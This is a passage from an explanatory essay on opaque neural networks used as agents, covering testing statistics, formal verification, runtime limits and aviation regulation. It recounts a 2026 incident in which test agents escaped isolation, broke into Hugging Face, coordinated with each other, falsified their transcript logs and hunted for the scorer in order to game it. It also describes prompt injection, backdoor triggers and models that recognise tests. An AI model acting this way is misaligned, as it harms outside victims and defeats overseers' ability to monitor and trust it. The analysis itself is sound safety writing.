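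AuditBench can't provide that proof, because Llama already had quirks before the researchers altered it. An investigator that reported one of those instead of the planted behaviour would have scored nothing, even though the fault was real. Researchers could instead test their tools on unplanned faults that someone has already confirmed by other means, such as the one in the taxi model.

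## What changes when an opaque network is connected to outside resources?

A network that just answers questions does harm only when somebody acts on a bad answer. Once a company connects it to a database, the internet or a machine, its output can take effect before anyone has read it. The connection doesn't make the weights harder to understand, but it makes mistakes more harmful.

### How a language model acts

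A language model produces text and nothing else. To let it act, a developer runs it inside an ordinary program that looks for requests in the text and carries them out. Suppose an online shop does this with complaints, and a customer writes that order 4417 arrived broken:

- The model reads the shop's instructions and the complaint, and writes a request to look up order 4417.
- The program sends the request to the shop's database and adds the result, a £40 kettle, to the end of the model's input.
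- The model reads the longer input and writes a request to refund £40.
- The program pays the refund and adds a confirmation to the input.
- The model writes a reply to the customer. The reply contains no request, so the program stops.

Developers call a model in a loop like this an agent. With c for the input so far, M for the model and E for the program that carries out requests, each round is:

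request = M(c)

result = E(request)

next c = c + request + result

The program E is conventional software. An engineer can read it and add a line that refuses any refund above £50, but nobody can check M by reading it.

The developer also controls less and less of the input as the loop runs. After the first round, the input includes the model's own output, as it did for the taxi models, and replies from systems that other people may control.

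### Four kinds of access

How much a mistake matters depends on what the program can reach.

| The agent can | Who could suffer | Can anyone undo it? | How soon could a person step in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a database | The people in the records | Not if the information leaks | Often much later, because reading changes nothing that anyone would notice |
| Write to a database | The owner and everyone who relies on the records | Usually, with a backup, if nobody has acted on the false entries yet | When someone spots a wrong entry, which may take minutes or months |
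| Use an open network | Anyone with a connected system, including people who never agreed to take part | Seldom, because copies and messages are out of the owner's reach | When the victim notices and works out whom to contact |
| Move a machine | People nearby | Not an injury | Within seconds, or too late |

Permission to read data is the safest of these as long as the information goes nowhere else. If the model also has an internet connection, it could send the records to a stranger, and restoring a backup would not undo that. Databases often hold passwords too, which a model with read-only access could use to make changes in another system. A company that approves each permission separately can miss what they allow in combination.

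Requiring a person to approve every action could prevent many of these harms. But it would slow the agent to human speed, and companies often use agents because they are faster than people.

### Ten failures a day, or a thousand at once

If one act in 100,000 is harmful, and all the copies of a model together perform a million acts a day, they will perform ten harmful acts a day on average. Having people check every act, at ten seconds each, would take about 2,800 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 350 people.

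An automatic check is cheaper. Suppose a network performs a million acts a day, about ten of them harmful, and the check catches 99% of the harmful acts but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would miss about one harmful act every ten days, but it would also raise about 10,000 alarms a day, of which about ten would be real. Staff who see a thousand false alarms for every real one may soon start to dismiss them all.

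Long tasks add to the risk. At the same rate of one harmful act in 100,000, an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing harm over ten acts and a nearly 1 in 10 chance over 10,000 acts.

The average of ten a day also doesn't show how the failures are spread out. If they were independent, there would be between two and 20 almost every day, and a company could plan for that. But copies of one model have the same weights, so an input that causes one copy to fail will probably cause the others to fail too. Suppose the fault appears only in a situation that arises on one day in 100, and that one act in 1,000 is harmful on that day. The bad day will have 1,000 harmful acts and the other 99 will have none. The average is still ten a day, but a month's trial would have about a three-in-four chance of finding no failures.

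A second clerk often catches what the first one missed. A second copy of the same model is a weaker check because it may have the same fault. Human staff also share blind spots, especially if they had the same training, but a hundred clerks rarely make the same mistake at once.

### Text from strangers

A conventional program keeps commands and data apart. If a customer types "refund everyone" into a complaint form, the shop's software only stores the words. A language model receives the shop's instructions, the complaint and the database results as one long string of tokens. Which parts it treats as instructions depends on what it learned in training.

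Someone who puts an instruction into an email or web page that the agent will read may be able to influence what the agent does, which security researchers call prompt injection. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, and this often works, but nobody can inspect the weights and find the rule that separates the owner's instructions from a stranger's. The problem is worse if the model has a planted backdoor, because an attacker who knows the trigger only needs to get it into something the model reads.

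Agents can also influence one another in this way, as they did in a serious incident in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face break-in

That month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it had removed some of its product safeguards to measure the most the models could do. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

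Three outside investigators, one of them from the AI safety group Redwood Research, studied the agents' behaviour. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

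The two reports give this sequence of events:

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with others, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out an internal server, and staff discover that someone has taken administrator control of it |
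| 7 July | OpenAI makes repairs and resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved |

The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's site. They obtained passwords and other credentials, saw a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says the agents went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They also broke into a server that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal, and used someone's account on another service. OpenAI reports no effect on its own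 customers' data, but it had to start rebuilding part of its research infrastructure and stopped all work with the research model.

The victims had no part in the test. They could cancel passwords, but they could not make the copied code private again. The people best placed to stop the agents found out late. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, which is at least one every nine seconds, and that Hugging Face did not know at first which model was responsible. OpenAI discovered the breach nine days after the first commands ran on Hugging Face's systems. By then Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said the company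 strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

The failures were also correlated. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that, of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. We would expect this from copies with the same fault, but the agents were also reading one another's messages, so a shared fault may not be the only cause. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that led back to a single coordinating agent. METR notes that agents may have treated such requests as instructions. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it now plans to train them to be more cautious about messages from unverified sources.

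Only 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched took part on the board. They differed from the rest largely in which tasks they were given and how long they had to work. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. They made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the board. Agents that had longer to work were also more likely to take part. A trial with solvable tasks and short time limits could easily have made the same model look safe.

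According to METR, the agents found a shortcut to the answers within hours but didn't expect it to be enough. They had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would check their transcripts, the logs of everything they wrote and did, and reject any answer obtained by cheating. Much of the attack on Hugging Face was a search for information about this scorer. METR believes OpenAI had never implemented such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and got full marks. Anyone who judged the model by its score would then have concluded that it was extremely good at the test.

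### What the investigators could read

METR worked mainly from the message board, which had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts included each agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI searched for causes in the same kind of material, reviewing chains of thought, actions and final outputs from millions of training and test runs. Neither report describes evidence from activations or weights.

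The chains of thought showed reasoning that a list of commands would not have. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and then carried on. One gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. METR searched all the transcripts for agents that considered warning a person and found between three and six, none of which gave a warning.

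A chain of thought can therefore provide some of what people want from interpretability. It works best on long tasks, because the model takes its own earlier reasoning as input, and a plan that takes thousands of steps has to be stored somewhere. But the reasoning is still an output of opaque weights, and it can leave out something that affected the action or include something that didn't.

Researchers can check for this by editing the reasoning and seeing whether the model's action changes. METR couldn't do this with the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't use the model either.

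The records also had weaknesses. METR estimates that it had a bit over 90% of the relevant activity on the board. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had falsified passages so that the log showed a different command or result from the real one. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it can't rule out subtler ones. The agents aimed to fool the automated scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs of attempts to deceive people.

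Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, since many were millions of tokens long, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading. METR warns that these copies made mistakes, often sided with the agents they were reading about, and might have been deceptive undetected. METR had little choice, because the work would otherwise have taken far longer, but a copy of a model may share the faults it is checking for.

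Even the agents' motive is uncertain. Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's investigation, reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test. METR later had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The AI judged the scorer to be the main target for about 60 of them and answers or other agents' transcripts for about 30, but most had mentioned both. METR considers the two motives hard to separate and did not have time to check the classifications carefully. An observer who could see which representations led to the decision might be able to determine the motive, but transcripts show only what the agents wrote.

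The agents' written reasoning was unusually frank. They went to great lengths to change the record of their actions, but METR found no evidence that they tried to disguise their chains of thought, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought. If a developer penalised reasoning that mentioned cheating, the model might learn to cheat without mentioning it. AuditBench gives some reason to worry about this, since its investigator had more trouble with models that had learned not to confess.

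### Was opacity a cause?

Much of the blame lies with how OpenAI set up and supervised the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and says its incident response leaders didn't grasp the message board's significance when staff first dealt with it.

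OpenAI has also tested what its missing safeguards would have done:

- The instructions and surrounding software from its products could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.
- A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs it tried.
- Its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

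OpenAI produced these results itself, knowing what to look for, but they are plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Staff now aim to stop suspicious activity if they can't explain it within 30 minutes, so a day's warning would have given them ample time. None of these measures requires anyone to understand the weights. Better isolation would also have helped, although OpenAI couldn't have closed every gap because some of the flaws the agents used were previously unknown.

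The case for blaming opacity starts with the fact that when OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, it didn't know how readily the model would attack systems outside the test. It knew only that the model might be good at attacking software, which is what the test measures. OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent and to collaborate, and the training had produced other habits as well. When the company later reviewed one of the training runs, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply, and that agents had received rewards for getting around obstacles in ways nobody intended. If OpenAI had been able to read these habits in the weights, it could have known about them before the test began.

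But OpenAI found the trend by rereading chains of thought, which it could have done earlier without any tools for reading weights. The lack of monitoring therefore explains more of what happened in July than opacity does. The same opaque model would have done Hugging Face no harm if the isolation had held. Had OpenAI fully understood the model, with everything else unchanged, the outcome would still have depended on whether it acted on that knowledge, and it had already failed to act on warnings that were much easier to read.

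Opacity matters more for the repairs. OpenAI believes that the improvised message boards grew out of training with its official collaboration tool, where working with other agents earns a reward. Transcripts can make this claim about what the model learned plausible, but they can't confirm it. If it is right, training against message boards might also weaken the collaboration that OpenAI wants. If it is wrong, the new training could get rid of message boards and leave the real cause in place. The hundredfold reduction shows that different instructions and software change the behaviour, but not why they do or when they would stop working.

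The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address the root causes. METR and OpenAI agreed to exclude both questions from METR's own investigation. Researchers could study these questions by running the research model again, changing its reasoning and examining its activations, but OpenAI would need to release the model's weights from restricted storage.

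## Can testing, proof and outside limits stand in for understanding?

People already trust many things whose workings nobody can read. An examiner, for example, licenses a driver without knowing how the driver's brain works. Engineers can likewise try to justify trust in a neural network without reading its weights. They can run it many times and count the failures, prove that it never gives certain outputs, or surround it with simpler equipment that prevents the worst accidents. They have more experience doing this with cars, aircraft and robots than with language models, so this section starts with those machines.

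### How much a clean record shows

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time it runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n clean runs can ask how high p could be before a record like this became surprising. The usual threshold is a chance of 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

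p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean runs, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A system with a higher rate would have 300 clean runs less than 5% of the time. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but 300 runs can't show that.

Under this rule, ruling out rare failures takes a very large number of tests. If an agent performs a million acts a day and its owner would accept one harmful act a year, the owner needs to show that the rate of harmful acts is below 1 in 365 million. That requires about 1.1 billion acts without a harmful one, which would take three years of use, and someone would have to check every act.

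Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this kind of reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to cover this distance without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about twelve and a half years. If one person died along the way, the 3 in the formula would become 4.7, and the cars would need about 435 million miles.

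Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes even longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate of 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 55 fatal accidents (assuming one death in each) and the safer cars about 44. Chance typically moves a count of 44 up or down by six or seven, so a gap of 11 is only just convincing. According to the same paper, the RAND estimate uses a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The paper proposes a method designed for between zero and ten fatal crashes.

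Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries from self-driving cars. The fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive the necessary miles, so companies couldn't have proved the cars safe this way before selling them.

### What driverless cars have shown since

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, now has far more evidence than anyone had in 2016. It reports over 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It also reports 82% fewer crashes causing injury and 95% fewer causing serious injury or worse than its benchmark for human drivers, regardless of who was at fault.

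Waymo compiled these figures itself, but it wasn't entirely free to choose the data. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), an early study by Waymo staff, took its crash data from the reports that companies must file with the American road safety regulator. According to Quartz (2026), the company's research has been peer-reviewed and includes a collaboration with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

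The difference is also much too large to be luck. For the 220 million miles up to March, Waymo reports 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark, or 47 fewer. That implies about 50 crashes for human drivers and about three for Waymo. Because three is a small count, Waymo's true average for that distance could be as high as 7.8 (by the same 5% standard), but even that would be less than a sixth of the human figure. The remaining doubt is mostly about whether the benchmark is a fair comparison, since an error there wouldn't shrink as the miles accumulated.

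The 270 million miles are close to RAND's 275 million, but they don't pass RAND's test, which requires a record with no deaths. Waymo's summary gives no count of deaths. RAND's human rate also covers all kinds of road, while Waymo compares its cars with people driving in the same areas. The evidence is strong for serious injuries because they happen often enough to measure. At the human rate, a serious-injury crash happens about once in 4.4 million miles in those areas, while a death happens once in 92 million miles nationally.

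Waymo also didn't collect this evidence before putting its cars on the road, as Kalra and Paddock had predicted nobody could. In 2023, Kusano and colleagues had only 7.1 million miles of data. By the rule of three, even a record with no deaths would have been consistent with a rate as high as 42 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly 40 times the human rate. Passengers were already riding in the cars and were exposed to this uncertainty while the company reduced it.

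### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The rule of three applies only to conditions like those in the test. Quartz reports that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Suppose cars that have never killed anyone on such roads start to drive one mile in 1,000 on snow, where they kill one person every 10,000 miles. Their overall death rate would be 10 per 100 million miles, about nine times the human rate, and no amount of testing on dry roads would have revealed this.

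The system also has to stay the same. Retraining changes the weights, so a strict tester would start counting again from zero after every update. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 5 in July, which leaves little time for a billion trials of either. Discarding all the earlier evidence seems too strict for a small update, but how much of it still applies depends on what the update did to the mechanism. As we saw earlier, two networks that both compute a number's distance from zero can give the same result on every test and then give different answers after the same retraining.

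Finally, the system has to behave the same way whether or not someone is testing it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during them. Engineers had written that code, and investigators could eventually find it. But a language model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it to. As we saw, Anthropic reported in 2026 that some Claude models recognise tests, and that one became more deceptive when researchers suppressed this recognition.

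If a model can recognise tests, its estimated failure rate can be too low. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests, so the rule of three puts its failure rate below 0.1%. If it recognised 90% of them as tests and always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the other 300 are evidence of how it behaves in use, and the limit rises to 1%. If it recognised all of them, the tests provide no evidence of how it behaves in use. Testers can't just discard the tests the model recognised, because it doesn't always write that it has noticed.

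Waymo's figures largely avoid this problem because they come from real trips. A developer could also count an agent's failures in real use, but those failures would have real consequences. Replaying past sessions is safer, but it works only if the agent can't tell that it's in a replay.

A short test is enough only when the examiner already understands roughly what sort of thing is taking it. People get a driving licence after a much shorter test than these standards require of machines, because examiners already know a great deal about people. By the rule of three, 20 miles without a mistake shows only that the candidate makes fewer than about 15 mistakes per 100 miles. But the candidate has the same kind of eyes and brain as millions of other drivers, doesn't want to die, and will probably stop at every red light after stopping at one. Nobody has comparable background knowledge about a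 new network. The taxi model that found the shortest route 97% of the time would have passed most driving tests, but it failed as soon as there were detours.

### Proving that an output cannot occur

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines the task for a network Φ, a set X of inputs and a set S of unsafe outputs. A program called a verifier has to show that:

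for every x in X, Φ(x) is not in S

The set X usually contains far too many inputs to run one by one. It might be every picture that differs from a certain photograph by no more than a small amount in each pixel. The verifier therefore works out what the network can do with the whole set at once. The adding network for XOR shows how:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

Suppose again that an output above 1 would open a valve that has to stay shut, and let each input be any number from 0 to 1. The inputs then add up to between 0 and 2, so h₁ is between 0 and 2 and h₂ is between 0 and 1. If we treat the two neurons separately, y could be anywhere from 0 − 2 × 1 = −2 to 2 − 2 × 0 = 2. These limits are correct but too loose to show that the valve stays shut. To reach the upper limit, h₁ would have to be 2 while h₂ is 0, which can't happen.

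The verifier then splits the problem into two cases, h₂ off and h₂ on. This leads to the algebra we used earlier for this network, in which y never exceeds 1, so no input in the range can open the valve.

The most successful verifiers work in much this way, calculating limits for whole ranges and splitting the problem into cases when those limits are too loose. But each neuron that could be either on or off may double the number of cases. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that this verification problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is always fast, and most computer scientists doubt one exists.

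The same researchers tried their verifier on networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The system has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights. Each network takes five numbers describing the two aircraft, such as the distance between them, and scores five possible instructions. The instruction with the lowest score becomes the advice. One property to prove is that the network never advises "no turn needed" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

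Verifiers have improved greatly since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three of the 13 competing tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved 139 of the properties and showed the other 47 to be false by giving an input that violates each one. An engineer can use such an input to reproduce the fault, which is more helpful than learning only that the proof failed.

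The competition's overall winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN, had these results on ACAS Xu and four other sets of networks:

| Networks | Weights in each | Checks | Proved | Shown to be false | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
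| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| A large image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The tool settled every check on the largest network, so the number of weights clearly isn't the main obstacle. Those checks cover changes to a single photograph, sometimes to just one pixel, so most of the network's neurons may never switch on or off. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but attention multiplies activations together, which makes tight limits harder to calculate. Their checks were also unusually hard, because the organisers of that set had removed those a simple method could prove. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. These may be correct, but the organisers had also removed cases with known counterexamples, so the set is a poor way to catch false proofs.

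The traffic-sign result matters most for a car. The 45 checks use at most nine pictures, each with five limits on how much its pixels may change. No tool proved any of the 45 properties, but in 36 cases the winning tool found a change that makes the network misclassify the picture, which is a useful warning.

Verifiers are programs, so they can have faults too. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers wrote it in two months, mostly with the help of Claude Opus 4.8. A claimed proof is harder to check than a claimed counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to supply proofs that another program can check.

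### Why nobody can prove "do no harm"

For ACAS Xu, an engineer can write both the inputs and the forbidden outputs as inequalities. "The other aircraft is straight ahead" becomes a range of angles, and "no turn needed" means that option has the lowest of five scores. To prove that a language model does no harm, someone would first have to describe every text it might receive and every output that would be harmful.

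Describing the inputs a proof must cover is already difficult. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a proof about all inputs is practical only when a formal rule describes the set, such as a pattern that every text in it follows. If the set is all texts up to a certain length, a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. A verifier that can use the weights might do better, as such verifiers do with images, but the set would still contain every instruction of that length or less that an attacker could write.

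A Lipschitz bound, which limits how much a model's output can change when its input changes a little, is a better solution for images than for language. A slightly brighter photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog. But "Delete the duplicate records" and "Delete the customer records" differ by only one word, and a useful model has to respond to them very differently. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* adds that such bounds overestimate the possible change by more with each layer, and prevent the model from focusing its attention sharply on the words that matter.

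The harmful outputs are even harder to describe. A network's request to delete customer 4417's record is correct if the customer asked the company to erase it, and harmful if a stranger asked. The output is the same in both cases, so no rule about the output alone can distinguish them. A complete rule would have to refer to who the customer is, what they wanted and perhaps what the law says, and the verifier has none of this information. A developer could train a second network to classify outputs as harmful or acceptable, then try to prove that it always accepts the first network's outputs. But this would prove only that the outputs meet the second network's criteria, which are also opaque.

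The sentence classifiers in the table show how far researchers have got with language. Some of them recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, which matters because chatbots must not pretend to be human. The researchers reworded each question several ways and used a language model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers. They then found the smallest box that contained all the versions and checked whether a small network classified every point in it correctly. The network misclassified at least one point in 662 of the 1,080 boxes.

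The 418 proofs are valid, but they cover only the small classifier, not the language model that produced the 30 numbers. A new wording of the question might also fall outside the box, where the proofs don't apply. Some of the 662 failures may be harmless, since a point in the box doesn't necessarily correspond to any sentence.

Some useful properties of a language model's output are easy to write down, such as "never requests a refund above £50", but there is little reason to prove them from the weights. An ordinary program can check each request and block any that break the rule, which gives the same protection with almost no effort. A proof is worthwhile mainly when blocking the output is not an option, as when an aircraft needs an instruction immediately.

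### Limits that hold whatever the network does

Engineers call the version of this idea that acts while a machine is running runtime assurance. An unchecked controller runs the machine most of the time, while a simple monitor tracks a few measurements. Near a safety limit, the monitor switches control to a backup that engineers have checked thoroughly. American F-16 fighters use a similar design, with the pilot in place of the unchecked controller. A computer compares the aircraft's path with a map of the ground. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, for whatever reason, the computer rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

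A warehouse robot is a simpler case to calculate. Suppose a neural network steers it, and the motors can't move it faster than 2 metres a second. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead, and a small program checks that distance ten times a second. When the program brakes, the brakes take 0.2 seconds to act and then reduce the speed by 2 metres a second every second. In the worst case, the robot crosses the limit just after a check and keeps moving at full speed:

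- It travels 0.2 metres in the 0.1 seconds before the next check.
- It travels 0.4 metres in the 0.2 seconds before the brakes act.
- It travels 2² ÷ (2 × 2) = 1 metre while braking.

The total is 1.6 metres. If the program brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than that, the robot will stop before it hits anything stationary. An engineer would add a margin for error, and could also let the robot approach obstacles slowly. By the same calculation, a robot 1 metre from an obstacle can travel at about 1.5 metres a second and still stop in time.

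The argument takes only a few lines and doesn't depend on the weights, so it would be just as short for a network with a trillion of them. It still holds if the developer retrains the network, if someone has planted a backdoor in it, or if the network can recognise a test. Neither testing nor verification gives this much assurance for so little work.

The guarantee depends on everything outside the network. A person walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres a second covers almost 2 metres in the 1.3 seconds it needs to stop, so the limit would have to be about 3.6 metres. The scanner could miss a glass door. The program needs its own connection to the brakes so that the network can't override it. If the distance came from a second neural network that looked for people in camera images, the guarantee would only be as reliable as that network. This is a serious problem for cars, which can't brake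 for both a child and a plastic bag, and so have to distinguish them at a distance.

The guarantee also covers only one kind of collision, so the robot could still deliver every parcel to the wrong shelf. If the monitor brakes too readily, staff may be tempted to disable it.

### The position of Europe's aviation regulator

Aviation regulators, who enforce some of the strictest safety rules of any industry, are now deciding what to require of components that learn from data. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) explains why its usual methods don't fit these components. For conventional software, engineers break each safety requirement into smaller ones and trace those to the code. EASA says a learned system's behaviour may be difficult to describe fully in this way, and its performance depends heavily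 on the data.

EASA asks applicants to state what such a system is for and the conditions in which it may operate, and to show that it works reliably within them. They must also justify their choice of data, test abnormal situations and monitor the system in service. EASA does not ban these systems or require anyone to explain their weights, but users and authorities should get enough explanation to understand the system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, at a level that suits the risk. EASA insists that introducing AI can't lower safety expectations, and warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

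The agency distinguishes levels of automation. Level 0 systems gather and analyse information without a link to decisions, Level 1 systems assist people, and Level 2 systems can act automatically under human oversight. Level 3 systems may operate with little or no real-time human intervention.

These requirements are still mostly proposals. In November 2025, EASA published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the specifications are meant to prepare the industry for Levels 1 and 2, and that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of its third concept paper on AI, which covers Level 3 and systems that learn by trial and error, and it took comments on the draft until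 August. Meanwhile, EASA has been applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular product.

One of EASA's principles is close to runtime assurance. A tool may not need approval if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but if people rely on them without that check in safety-related work, EASA wants the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk. This is sensible because it puts the effort where a mistake could get through. It works best when checking an answer is easier than producing it, which is often true of a route or a repair schedule but less often of an instruction a pilot must follow within seconds.

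EASA's approach to approving learned components without an explanation of their weights relies heavily on a declared set of operating conditions. An aircraft component does one job, with known inputs, in an industry that investigates its accidents thoroughly. Such approval doesn't show that understanding is unnecessary for a general-purpose language model connected to the internet, which has no comparable list of conditions, so even EASA's first questions would be hard to answer.

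### Networks and databases have no braking distance

Runtime assurance needs a limit that a simple device can measure and a safe state to fall back on. The warehouse robot has both, since a scanner can measure distance and standing still is safe. The robot also can't cross 1.6 metres instantly, so the monitor always has time to act. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, but it can climb or fly level as its safe state for a while.

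An agent with access to an open network often has none of these advantages. Nobody can measure how close it is to leaking a secret, because a message that reveals one may look like any other. A single command can take the agent from harmless to harmful, with no gradual approach for a monitor to detect. Stopping it afterwards doesn't help much, since a message can't be taken back once sent. Stopping can even cause harm if the agent has taken payment for an order it hasn't yet sent.

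Databases are somewhat better because many can group several changes into a transaction, which either takes effect completely or not at all. A monitor that detects a problem before the transaction ends can cancel all of it. This gives the agent a safe state, but the monitor still needs a measurable limit. For example, a program can stop an agent once it has changed 100 records in an hour, but it can't count how many of those changes are wrong.

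Limits work well when the harm adds up in a unit that a program can count. Suppose the shop's refund program refuses any refund above £50 and stops all refunds after £2,000 in a day. The shop can then lose at most £2,000 a day to bad refunds, whatever the model writes and however many copies fail at once. Further requests go to a person, which is slow but safe. The shop can set the daily limit by deciding how much it can afford to lose, without knowing anything about the model.

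Permissions and isolation are meant to make everything beyond a boundary unreachable, rather than to stop an agent as it gets near. Their guarantee also doesn't depend on the weights, but it is only as strong as the software that enforces it. The robot's controller can't look for mistakes in the scanner's code, but a language model that writes software may find mistakes in the system that contains it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. An engineer can calculate a braking distance because a more capable network doesn't make the brakes worse. With software barriers, the engineer also has to estimate how good the model is at getting past them, which requires testing the model or understanding it.

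## Should access wait until the internals can be examined?

Testing can miss rare disasters, and software barriers hold only if the model can't find a way past them. A cautious person might conclude that companies should keep opaque systems away from anything important until someone can look inside and check them. The argument runs:

1. An AI system with access to outside resources can cause serious harm.
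2. Watching how it behaves can't rule that harm out.
3. Examining its internals could.
4. Access should therefore wait until someone can examine them.

The conclusion also holds only if the drawbacks of waiting are smaller than the harm it would prevent, and if no less burdensome protection would work as well. Most prominent writers who favour caution ask for much less than a general wait.

### Which connections are dangerous?

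The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that network access can lead to serious harm. A model that can only sort one person's holiday photographs can do very little. People who want to delay access therefore need to say which kinds they mean.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, draw the line according to how much of a program's behaviour the model decides. They worked at Hugging Face and published the paper 17 months before the break-in. Their scale has five levels:

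| Name | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does | Everything |
| Router | Which of the program's branches to follow | How each branch works |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | Which functions it can choose from |
| Multi-step agent | Which step to take next, and when to stop | Which functions exist |
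| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

Mitchell and colleagues oppose only the last level, which they define as covering systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They accept semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control. At the first four levels, developers choose the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes new code can create security breaches that no developer foresaw.

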